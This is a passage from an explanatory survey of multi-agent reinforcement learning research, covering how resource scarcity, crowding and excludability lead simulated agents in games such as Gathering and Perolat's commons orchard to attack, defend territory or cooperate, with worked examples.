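# How Resource Scarcity and Crowding in Training Environments Make AI Agents Compete or Cooperate

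## What scarcity, crowding and rivalry mean for artificial agents

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. It may move a dot around a grid, drive a small robot, or write the next message in a negotiation. When several agents share an environment, each can affect what the others are able to get, through what it takes or just where it stands. Some groups of agents end up fighting over resources or shutting rivals out, while others hold back or help. Researchers in several fields study what leads to each outcome. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error from rewards in a shared environment. In artificial life and evolutionary robotics, programs and robot controllers evolve over generations. More recent experiments use agents built on large language models.

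The causes researchers study are mostly simple features of the environment, such as how much there is to share, how many agents share it, and whether one agent can keep the others away from it. The subject matters for AI safety because designers choose these features when they train a system. If scarcity during training makes agents combative, a designer might get gentler agents by training them in a different environment. Testing that idea first requires distinguishing the several things "scarcity" can mean.

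### Ten apples, thirty apples and a gate

A resource is scarce when the supply per agent is less than the agents could gather or use, so scarcity depends on the agents as well as the resource. For example, a small grid orchard with ten apples and two agents has five apples per agent. Apples are scarce if each agent could use eight, because the supply is then three short per agent, but not if neither could use more than four.

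If the same orchard instead holds six agents and thirty apples, there are still five apples per agent, so apples are as scarce as before. But three times as many agents now move around the same squares, blocking paths and reaching the same tree at the same time. Crowding means that so many agents share a space that they get in one another's way, whatever the total supply. An experimenter who adds agents without adding apples raises both crowding and scarcity, and can't tell afterwards which one changed the behaviour.

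Putting the thirty apples behind a wall with one gate leaves the six agents with the same supply but raises excludability, which is how easily one agent can keep others away from a resource. To keep the apples to itself, an agent in the open orchard would have to chase five rivals across the whole grid, but now it can block the gate by standing in one square. The gate may also cause congestion, which happens when more agents try to use a resource at once than it can serve. If only one agent can pass through at a time, a queue forms even when no agent is guarding the gate and there are apples left over at the end of the day.

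An agent may lose more than it gains by guarding a gate, even one that is easy to guard. Ecologists have analysed this trade-off in animals that defend food. When food is sparse, the area an animal needs is too large to patrol, and when food is very plentiful, a guard wastes time it could spend eating. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* (Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle, 2014) sets out the resulting expectation that defence should usually peak when food is moderately abundant and moderately clumped. More competitors also mean more intrusions, which make defence more demanding. So the agent at the gate is better placed than a guard in the open orchard, but five rivals could still keep it too busy to gather anything.

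The apples in all these orchards are rival, meaning that an apple one agent takes is no longer there for another. A map of the orchard would not be rival, since six agents can read it as well as two. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) treats rivalry and excludability as matters of degree and combines them to define four types of goods. Private goods, such as food and clothing, are rival and easy to withhold. Public goods, such as weather forecasts, are neither rival nor easy to withhold. A theatre is a toll good because it can turn people away at the door, although one more spectator takes little away from the others. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, are rival but hard to exclude others from. The open orchard is a common-pool resource, and the gate makes it somewhat more like a private good.

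### Stocks that regrow

The apples described so far grow only once, but many shared resources renew themselves. The stock of such a resource is the amount present, and the flow is the amount that regrows per unit of time. According to Ostrom's earlier book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), users must not, on average, withdraw a renewable resource faster than it replenishes if it is to last. But the flow depends on the stock. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built this dependence into an artificial orchard where apples regrow faster when there are more unpicked apples nearby, and where a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts.

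An agent that picks an apple too early gets the whole apple but bears only part of the damage. Economic theory, as Perolat and colleagues summarise it, predicts that agents will keep taking while their own share of the added damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. In an invented example, picking one apple too early means three fewer apples grow later, and all the agents would have shared those three equally. With six agents, the picker gains one apple and loses half of one, so it picks. If there are only two agents, it loses one and a half and does better to wait. A sole owner would lose all three. The number of agents therefore matters even when they don't get in each other's way. A fence can also protect the stock by giving one agent sole access, though the others may then get nothing.

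Computers can be commons too. *Governing the Commons* lists mainframes alongside fishing grounds, with users taking processing time as fishers take fish. Overusing a computer or a bridge mainly causes congestion (although a bridge can collapse), but too many boats can both crowd a fishery and destroy its ability to produce fish. Ostrom's essay *Reformulating the Commons* distinguishes congestion within one period from harvesting heavy enough to destroy the stock.

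### Using things up and getting in the way

Ecologists distinguish two ways in which animals compete for food, and the distinction also applies to artificial agents. In exploitative competition, an agent harms its rivals by consuming resources they would otherwise have used, even if they never meet. In interference competition, an agent obstructs its rivals' access to the resource. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* (Holdridge, Cuellar-Gempeler and terHorst, 2016) includes both aggressive forms of interference, such as guarding and hoarding, and passive forms, such as bumping and accidental blocking.

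Definitions of interference vary. Rosa, Salvidio and Costa (2023), in *Disentangling Exploitative and Interference Competition on Forest Dwelling Salamanders*, define it as active prevention, which would leave out the bumping. Other biologists speak of scramble and contest competition, and *Collective intelligence facilitates emergent resource partitioning through frequency-dependent learning* likewise reserves "contest" for active exclusion. The broad definition seems more useful for artificial agents. Six agents in a narrow corridor collect fewer apples because they get in one another's way, whether or not any of them has learned to attack, and an observer who sees only the lost apples could mistake congestion for aggression.

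The two kinds also respond differently to extra supply. More nuts help squirrels that compete only by eating them. If one large squirrel hoards most of the nuts, Holdridge and colleagues point out, adding more mostly enlarges the hoard. They use a standard equation for how fast a single consumer feeds:

f = aRC^m / (1 + ahRC^m)

R is the amount of resource and C is the density of consumers. The constant a reflects how quickly a consumer finds food, h is the time it needs to handle each item, and m measures interference. Consumer density has no effect when m is 0, and only the ratio of resource to consumers matters when m is −1.

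We can apply this to the first two orchards, ignoring handling time. When m is 0, each of the six agents starts out gathering three times as fast as each of the two did, because apples are three times as dense. The orchard also empties three times as fast, so the average haul is still five apples. When m is −1, interference from the extra agents exactly offsets the higher density of apples, and each agent gathers at the same rate as in the two-agent orchard. When m is below −1, each of the six gathers more slowly than each of the two did, even though the supply per agent is the same. Keeping apples per agent constant therefore keeps the agents' circumstances constant only when m is −1.

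### The social dilemma

Competition becomes a problem for the group when each agent gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. The usual model is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, label the payoffs R, the reward to each when both cooperate; P, the punishment to each when both defect; S, the "sucker" payoff to a cooperator whose partner defects; and T, the temptation payoff to that defector. The game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

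1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or suffering exploitation.
4. Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear. Both may hold.

Their numerical example of the best-known case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. These payoffs could be the number of apples each agent collects when six are ripe and defecting means chasing the other agent away. If both cooperate, each gets three apples. If only one defects, it loses some time to the chase but gets four, while the other gets none. If both defect, each has time to collect only one.

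| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is how many apples the agent on the left gets. Each agent gets more by chasing, whatever the other does. It gets four apples instead of three if the other doesn't chase, and one instead of none if the other does. But if both chase, they get one apple each, when they could have had three each if neither had.

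The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear, Chicken only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear. Changing the supply of a resource can turn one game into another. If the orchard holds twenty apples and neither agent can gather more than five in the time available, two peaceful agents now get five each. An aggressor who loses time to a chase still gets four, so the greed is gone. But if the victim of a chase still gets nothing and two fighting agents still get one each, the fear remains and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. In this made-up case, plenty removes the reason to attack a peaceful neighbour but not the reason to fight an aggressive one.

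Gathering apples for an hour takes many actions, so a single choice between two options models it poorly. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of a policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions, and that it comes in degrees. They score policies on some behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above another count as defecting, and any in between may get no label. Agents then play whole games using pairs of these policies, and their long-run returns give R, P, S and T. If those values meet the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Leibo's group devised this method for an apple-gathering game that became a model for later work on aggression.

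### Where the behaviour comes from

An agent in reinforcement learning begins by acting more or less at random and receives a number, the reward, as it goes along. The agents that Leibo and colleagues use keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. Experience corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the error in the agent's prediction: the reward r just received, plus the estimated value of the best action in the next situation s′, minus the value it had predicted. The factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and α sets the size of the correction. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries a random one. Agents can learn to attack even if attacking earns no reward in itself. If driving off a rival leaves more apples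 for the agent to collect, the reward from those apples raises its estimate for attacking. Each agent also treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

Artificial evolution works on a population. The experimenter scores each controller on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. An individual controller need not learn anything during its life. The mathematics is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show. They derive the change in the average level T of any trait in a model during training and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

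ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is an average and no longer the temptation payoff. In evolution, s is how much of the trait an individual has, and ω is its number of offspring relative to the average. In model training, s is how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The second term measures how the trait changes as it is passed on, and is zero if copies are exact. If two of four controllers guard gates, and each guard leaves 1.5 copies while each of the others leaves 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 and the share of guards rises from a half to three quarters. The equation applies whatever the reason for the guards' success. A trait can spread just because it tends to accompany success, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

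Prompting an already trained language model involves no such process. The model is also a policy, since it turns a prompt into probabilities over possible replies. Reinforcement learning would change its parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities, but a prompt does not. For example, the experimenter writes that ten apples remain for six agents and records what the model does. Any tendency to grab or to share came from earlier training, much of it on human writing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, warns that such training can pass on human biases. It mentions the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss as one of the human habits that impede negotiation. A model's behaviour can still change quickly within a conversation, because models pick up patterns from the text they are given.

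### Training effects and situation effects

Suppose an agent trained in an orchard with few apples attacks its neighbours. The current shortage may be causing the attacks, in which case they would stop if apples became plentiful. This is a situation effect, a change in behaviour caused by the agent's current environment. Or the agent may have learned from the earlier shortage to attack anywhere, which is a training effect, a change caused by the environment in which it was trained. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching the agent only in the orchard where it learned.

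Separating training effects from situation effects takes a crossed design. Researchers can train some agents in a scarce orchard and others in a plentiful one, stop all learning, and then observe both groups in both orchards. A difference between the groups in the same orchard is a training effect, and a difference in one group's behavior between orchards is a situation effect. One behavior can also involve both. An agent may have learned to attack only when few apples are in view, so it looks peaceful until apples run short. Its response to the shortage is a situation effect, but it learned the rule in training. An agent trained only in plenty may lack that rule, but its training didn't shape its behavior in a shortage either.

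*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a related distinction between selection pressures, which act through adaptation, and competitive pressures, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. The survey describes it as plausible that competitive training selects for aggression and deception, and recommends environments that reward cooperation. According to the survey, it was still largely unknown in early 2025 whether such effects persist after fine-tuning (a later round of training) or in tasks unlike the original ones.

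Choosing an AI's training environment to make it safer can work only if training effects exist and last. If competitive behaviour were purely a situation effect, training agents in plenty would not help once they faced a real shortage, and it would be better to change the supply or the rules where they work. Prompting experiments on a single model cannot settle this question, because the training never varies and the experiments can detect only situation effects.

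## Scarcity and aggression between learning agents

The best-known evidence that agents can learn to attack each other when resources are scarce comes from Gathering, a small computer game Leibo and colleagues built in 2017. Two agents pick apples in a shared space, and each can temporarily knock the other out of the game. Pairs trained with few apples attacked each other more than pairs trained with many. The result is almost ten years old, and the agents were tiny by current standards. It is still a useful place to start because attacks earn no reward in themselves, so an agent can benefit from one only through the extra apples it picks afterwards.

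### The Gathering game

Gathering takes place on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple reappears a set number of steps later. This delay is the same however few apples are left, so greedy picking can't permanently deplete the patch, as it can in Perolat's orchard. At each step an agent can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent for a set time. The removal itself brings neither agent a reward or a penalty.

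Each agent is a separate deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action from an image of the squares around the agent. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. At the start of training, an agent acts entirely at random, so about one action in eight is a shot. It acts at random less often as training goes on. Some of the random shots remove the rival, which lets the shooter pick extra apples, and so it learns to fire more often.

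Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removal lasted. They trained agents for 40 million steps under different combinations and measured the beam-use rate, which is the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in the game. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less aggressive otherwise. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the rate did change later, it almost always rose.

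Beam use is a rough proxy for aggression. It includes shots that miss and doesn't distinguish self-defence from unprovoked attacks. An agent that learned to aim better might fire less often and still remove its rival just as often. The rates also come from agents playing in the environment where they trained, so they don't distinguish the effects of training from those of the current situation.

### When an attack pays

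An example with invented numbers shows why supply matters so much. Let *S* be the number of apples the game supplies per step and *v* the most that one agent can gather per step. An attacker spends *a* steps aiming, during which it gathers nothing, and then removes its rival for *T* steps. (*S* and *T* here are unrelated to the payoffs of the same names.) Two peaceful agents each get half of what they can gather together.

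If S is at most v, one agent could gather everything alone. Sharing gives it S/2 per step, so removing the rival adds another S/2 per step for T steps, while aiming costs it S/2 per step for a steps:

gain ≈ (S/2)(T − a)

With S = 0.1, v = 0.2, T = 100 and a = 10, the attacker gains 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 apples from each removal.

If the supply rises to 0.6 apples per step, apples are left over, because the two agents can gather only 0.4 between them. Each agent collects 0.2 per step with or without its rival, so removing the rival gains it nothing, and it loses two apples during the ten steps it spends aiming. The same is true whenever S is at least 2v. When S is between v and 2v, the net gain from removing the rival shrinks as supply rises, and with these numbers it reaches zero at about 0.36 apples per step.

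The gain from a single attack is largest, at nine apples, when S equals v. If supply falls to 0.02 apples per step, removing a rival gains the attacker only 0.9 of an apple, because there is little to monopolise. Ecologists similarly expect animals to defend food most when it is moderately abundant. But a Q-learner usually takes whichever action has the higher estimate, even if the difference is small. Since an agent also gives up fewer apples by aiming when apples are scarce, attacking still has the higher estimate.

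Under the formula, longer removals benefit the attacker more. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal "conflict-cost", a confusing label because it suggests that longer removals discourage fighting, when the loss falls on the agent that gets hit. In the example with 0.1 apples per step, the attacker gains nothing from a removal of 10 steps, half an apple from one of 20 steps, and 4.5 apples from one of 100 steps. An agent can be shot even if it doesn't shoot, so a heavier loss gives it no reason to be peaceful and may give it a reason to shoot first.

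An attacker in Gathering gains only time alone, but attackers in some other simulated worlds benefit more directly. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes evolving populations in which a dead agent drops the resources it was carrying and its killer can eat them. Predation evolved there even though the agents have no reward signal, only survival and reproduction.

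### Payoffs from trained policies

Leibo and colleagues matched trained policies against each other to find out what kind of dilemma Gathering was. The peaceful policies came from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones from environments with scarce apples and long removals. For each combination of apple supply and removal length they tested, they averaged the rewards over repeated games to get an empirical payoff matrix, which is a payoff table filled with measured rewards.

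Not every matrix met the conditions for a social dilemma. Most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent does worse against an attacker than it would by fighting back. When both agents attack, they typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets.

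The invented numbers produce the same pattern with a few more assumptions. Suppose an attacker starts aiming again as soon as its victim returns, and the victim goes on picking at its usual rate until the beam hits it. Two attackers both stop picking to fight, and each wins half the fights. Over 1,000 steps, the agents collect roughly the following numbers of apples:

| Apples supplied per step | Each of two peaceful agents | Attacker facing a peaceful agent | Peaceful agent facing an attacker | Each of two attackers |
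|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 91 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 182 | 18 | 91 |

With 0.1 apples per step, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is mild because constant fighting reduces each agent's harvest by only about a tenth. One agent can pick all the apples by itself, so few go to waste while the other is out. With 0.6 apples per step, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, like the orchard with twenty apples. Constant fighting now reduces each agent's harvest by more than half, because one agent can't pick apples as fast as they appear.

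Measured payoffs, unlike invented ones, can be affected by how the agents were trained. The peaceful and aggressive policies came from different training environments, so some of the lost reward may come from the agents being unfamiliar with each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how large this effect can be. In a laser-tag game where hits earned points, agents from separate but otherwise identical training runs earned 34% less together than agents that had trained together. On a harder map, they earned 72% less. In an apple-gathering game with no tagging, the loss was only 0.3%. Leibo's game has both apples and a beam, so the loss there could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

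A year later, *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) independently found similar payoffs using a different method. The study produced peaceful agents by giving each one credit for half of its partner's reward. Its agents used an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy directly with the help of a second set of estimates. The researchers blended the selfish and peaceful policies in different proportions and played the blends against each other. Against a given partner, a more selfish agent earned more, but the pair's total was higher when both were cooperative. These results support the claim that Gathering contains a Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't show the effect of scarcity, since the apples always took 40 steps to come back.

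### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' patience under the same rules. More patient agents, with a discount factor γ closer to 1, attacked more, probably because an attacker gives up apples now to gain extra ones later. In the example with 0.1 apples per step, discounting later apples reduces the value of an attack from 4.5 apples to about 2.4 when γ is 0.99, the default in the experiments. When γ is 0.9, attacking makes a small loss, so the agent does better to keep picking. Where apples were very abundant, even patient agents didn't learn to attack. They couldn't pick apples as fast as they reappeared, so they had nothing to gain from being alone.

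Each agent learns from a constantly refreshed memory of recent steps. Leibo's group compared memories of 100,000 and one million steps and found that agents with the larger memory attacked less. The group suggests that extra experience of a rival helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim, so attacks succeed less often.

The effect of network size has attracted more interest, because Leibo and colleagues describe size as something like cognitive capacity. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports that larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity. The effect was reversed in Wolfpack, the same researchers' second game, so these results don't show that more capable agents are generally more hostile.

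In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and each gets more if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. Hunting alone counts as defection. Wolves learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when the partner could be further away and still count. Some wolves met first and then chased the prey together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before catching it.

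Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often in Wolfpack but attacked more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but to hit a moving rival it must track and aim. A wolf can chase prey without paying attention to its partner, but hunting together requires coordination. In each game, agents with larger networks got better at the harder behaviour. The effects of patience and memory size, by contrast, went in the same direction in both games. Patient agents defected more, which is a little surprising in Wolfpack, where waiting for a partner seems patient. Agents with larger memories defected less.

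A payoff matrix doesn't show this difference. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas as well as Chicken and Stag Hunt games, so it can have the same type of payoff matrix as Gathering even though a larger network pushes behaviour in opposite directions in the two games. To predict the effect of a more capable agent, a designer would need to know how hard cooperation is to carry out, as well as how much it is rewarded. The evidence on capacity comes from comparing two sizes of a very small network, so it gives little basis for predicting how a modern language model would behave.

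A later experiment supports the point about difficulty. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent earned 25 points for catching the stag together and 2 for a plant, but lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. All eight versions of the game had the same rewards, but the starting positions and the stag's movements could be predictable or random. When the stag moved towards the nearest agent, pairs learned to hunt it together at least some of the time. In three of the four versions where it wandered at random, they settled almost entirely for plants and rarely earned more than 4 points between them, out of a possible 50. The random movement made coordination harder without making resources scarcer.

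### Adding more agents

With only two agents, an attacker keeps the whole benefit of removing its rival. With more, everyone who remains gets a share. Keep the supply in the illustration at 0.05 apples per agent per step, and assume the remaining agents can pick the victim's share and divide it equally. With n agents the gain becomes:

gain ≈ 0.05 × (T/(n − 1) − a)

The attacker gains 4.5 apples per removal when there are two agents, 2 when there are three, and nothing when there are eleven, even though scarcity per agent is the same in every case. If the remaining agents always shared the benefit equally, the aggression in Gathering would mostly disappear in larger groups, because each attacker would help the others at a loss to itself. But an agent that removes the only neighbour near its tree may keep most of the benefit, however many agents there are elsewhere on the map.

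Games with hundreds of agents suggest that distance from food does matter. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) includes a game called Survivor, in which an agent gains 5 points for eating food and loses 0.1 for attacking another agent. In a game with 225 agents, the agents learned to gather food and left each other alone. With 630, the agents near the food rushed in to eat, while those further away formed groups and killed others. This division makes sense because an agent with no food in reach loses little by fighting. But adding agents made food scarcer and the map more crowded, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Learning was also centralised, unlike that of Leibo's independent agents, so the attacking groups may have been serving a shared interest.

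Another gathering game, in *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training very large groups, produced a similar mixture. The agents learned to rush for the food at first, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other. The Farama Foundation tells users of *Gather*, its environment for 495 agents, to expect peace until food becomes scarce, but this is a prediction about what training will produce, not additional evidence.

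Recent research still uses the idea of a sequential social dilemma but has largely moved away from the original scarcity experiment. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), "Gathering" refers to a different game, in which apples grow back faster near other apples. The nine environments in *SocialJax*, a benchmark suite by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), include shared orchards and a polluted river but not the two-agent Gathering game. Leibo is also an author of the suite's successor, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which keeps a version of the 2017 definition for larger groups and tests language models in games with regrowing resources.

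The closest recent work on Gathering replaces the learning agents with programs written by a language model. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used ten agents, and both apples and removed agents returned after 25 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to control the agents, then revised it three times using feedback on its performance. With only the average reward as feedback, the programs included elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When the feedback also covered measures such as equality and the number of agents still in play, the programs divided the map into territories and did not attack.

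The total harvest was about the same under both kinds of feedback, at roughly 4.6 apples per step with Gemini. So the richer feedback changed how the agents behaved without making them noticeably more productive, at least in this game. Because supply stayed fixed, the experiment can't show whether scarcity would have made the programs more aggressive.

These agents also had no separate interests. All ten ran the same program, and the language model was instructed to maximise the average reward per agent, so an attack could only take apples from one copy for the benefit of another. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego points out that this arrangement replaces the dilemma with a coordination problem. That follow-up used four agents and had a second AI system redesign the prompts, feedback and helper code around the program. Aiming only for the largest total harvest gave the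 four agents almost equal shares.

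## Exclusion and territory in shared resources that can run out

The agents in Gathering can fight over the apples but can't destroy the supply, unlike those in the commons game that Perolat and colleagues built the same year. In that game, twelve agents learned at the same time in one orchard. They first depleted it, and it recovered only after they had learned to attack one another.

### How a patch dies

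Each agent is an independent deep Q-network, as in Gathering, and earns 1 for each apple it picks. At every step, an empty square where apples can grow may produce a new one. The chance depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In a hypothetical patch of five squares shaped like a plus sign, far from any other apples, each square is within two squares of the other four. With three apples left, each of the two empty squares has a 0.05 chance of growing an apple per step, so the patch produces 0.1 apples per step on average. With two apples left, each of the three empty squares has a 0.01 chance, and the average drops to 0.03 apples per step. With none left, no apples grow until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

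An agent that always leaves three apples can take about 100 from this patch in one game, while an agent that strips it gets five. A sole owner should therefore leave the last three apples. The agents discount later rewards with γ = 0.99, so a steady 0.1 apples per step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 apples now, compared with three for stripping the patch. But if twelve agents would share the later apples equally, each share is worth only 0.83, and an agent gains more by stripping the patch even if all the others would hold back.

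Perolat's group trained a single agent with a small map to itself. It learned to harvest sustainably, and its policy was close to the best possible, whereas an agent moving at random on the same map sometimes ate every apple.

As in Gathering, agents can also fire a beam that brings no direct reward or penalty. Here, a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

### Four measures of a group

An agent can get better at picking apples while its group does worse, so individual rewards are a poor guide to what is going on. Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the group instead, and later researchers have kept them. Here N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in a game, and Rᵢ the number of apples agent i collects:

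- **Efficiency** is the total harvest per step, ΣRᵢ / T.
- **Equality** is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount. If one agent in twelve takes everything, it is 1/12.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a steady harvest that ends halfway scores about 250.
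- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step, so its maximum here is twelve.

The sustainability score depends only on when agents pick apples, so a group that spreads its picking evenly through the game gets the same score whether it picks a few apples or many. The peace score falls by the same amount whether the shooter was defending a patch, robbing a neighbour or firing at random.

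### Recovery through conflict

Training went through three phases. The first, which Perolat's group calls naïvety, lasted about 900 games. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever they came across, so inefficiently that the orchard stayed healthy. The total harvest was already close to its eventual peak. As the agents learned, they headed for the denser patches and stopped firing, because they detected no benefit from it.

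The second phase, tragedy, began when the agents became so good at picking apples that none were left about 500 steps into each game, and none could grow back. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

The recovery, which Perolat's group calls the maturity phase, began at around game 1,500. Where apples had become very scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves. They then began to tag one another in situations where apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until both were slightly above their original levels.

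Conflict helped because it temporarily removed harvesters from the orchard. If each agent is hit, on average, after every 50 steps of play, it spends a third of its time out of the game, which leaves about eight of the twelve picking at any moment. That may be few enough for the apples to regrow as fast as they are picked, even if no agent has learned to leave apples for the others.

When the researchers trained agents without a beam, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the game ended. The smaller number of active agents may not fully explain the beam's effect, because a beam also lets agents defend territory and takes up time the shooters could have spent picking. Randomly suspending agents that have no beam would be a cleaner test of that explanation.

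Conflict does not always restore the stock. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten agents in a recreation of the game. In the ordinary version, the average harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from 480 to 260. Neither recovered, although training ran past 5,000 games, and these agents were less peaceful than any others in the experiment. The recreation differs from the original game in its map and number of agents, among other things, so it is hard to say what caused the different result, but designers can't assume that a third phase will follow.

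Tagging spread from scarce situations to plentiful ones, apparently out of habit. But tagging when resources were plentiful might equally have benefited the agents by protecting the stock. Because the agents never stopped learning, the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

### Holding a territory

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it could claim part of the orchard for itself. The armed agent took over a small area and kept the others out. It covered less of the map than they did and collected more apples. It generally kept the apple stock there healthy, while the eleven unarmed agents stripped most of the rest of the map.

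In the next experiment, all twelve agents had beams and only the walls changed. One map had four regions with a single entrance each, another had two extra entrances per region, and a third had no interior walls. All three had the same number and arrangement of apples, which makes this an unusually clean test of excludability. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the harvest was. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn how to hold a region could take most of the rewards for a long time before the others caught up. Learning this first gave no such advantage on the maps with more entrances or no walls.

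A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in one corner were closer together and so grew back faster. This uneven supply made the early leader's advantage permanent, even though every agent had the same abilities and the same beam.

Ecologists call a territory economically defendable when the owner gains more from keeping rivals out than it spends on doing so. The idea explains why entrances matter. In another invented example, an agent can pick 0.2 apples per step if it does nothing else. A region yields 0.1 apples per step if somebody guards it, and agents elsewhere in the stripped orchard find only 0.02. Each intruder comes back 40 steps after being hit, which is 25 steps of removal and a 15-step walk. Driving one off takes the guard two steps at a gate but six in the open, where it has to give chase. The guard then collects the following number of apples per step:

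| Persistent intruders | Region with one gate | Region without walls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.09 | Cannot keep up |

With five intruders, a guard at the gate spends a quarter of its time on defence and can still pick everything the region produces. A guard in the open spends three quarters of its time on defence. With eleven intruders, defence in the open would take 66 steps of work in every 40 time steps, which is impossible. Crowding can therefore make a territory indefensible even when the supply inside it is unchanged.

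An agent gains from defending a territory when apples are neither very scarce nor very plentiful, as ecologists expect of animals. If the guarded region yields only 0.01 apples per step, the guard does better to leave. If any agent can pick 0.2 apples per step elsewhere, even a fence that takes no effort to maintain adds nothing. The experiments on walls are relevant to how much effort defence takes, but none varied the overall supply to test whether territories disappear at both extremes.

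In Perolat's study, the only agent able to tag others held open ground against eleven rivals. Presumably the rivals didn't all try to enter at once, and as they learned, they had reason to go where nobody would tag them.

### Five taggers and seven others

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the incentives in a group larger than two. For each of two choices, a line shows an agent's average return depending on how many of the others make each choice. If one line is always higher, a selfish agent should make the corresponding choice whatever the others do.

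Perolat and colleagues drew these diagrams for agents with and without a policy of tagging. After 3,000 games of training, taggers did better than non-taggers in every mixture, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve agents to tag. But the average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, even though each of those seven could have gained by switching to tagging. Because the group did best with some tagging, the game differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the group does best when nobody defects.

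The diagram also shows that once there were more than five non-taggers, turning another tagger into a non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. This is likely because the taggers had one fewer rival that could tag them, and the non-taggers had to share the unguarded area with one more agent. Earlier in training, after 500 games, every such change had lowered the returns of both groups.

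### Harm, property or both

An excluded agent loses 25 steps and whatever grows behind the gate. The eleven unarmed agents were clearly worse off than they would have been in a healthy orchard open to all. But if they would have stripped an open orchard anyway, they may have lost little by being kept out of one corner.

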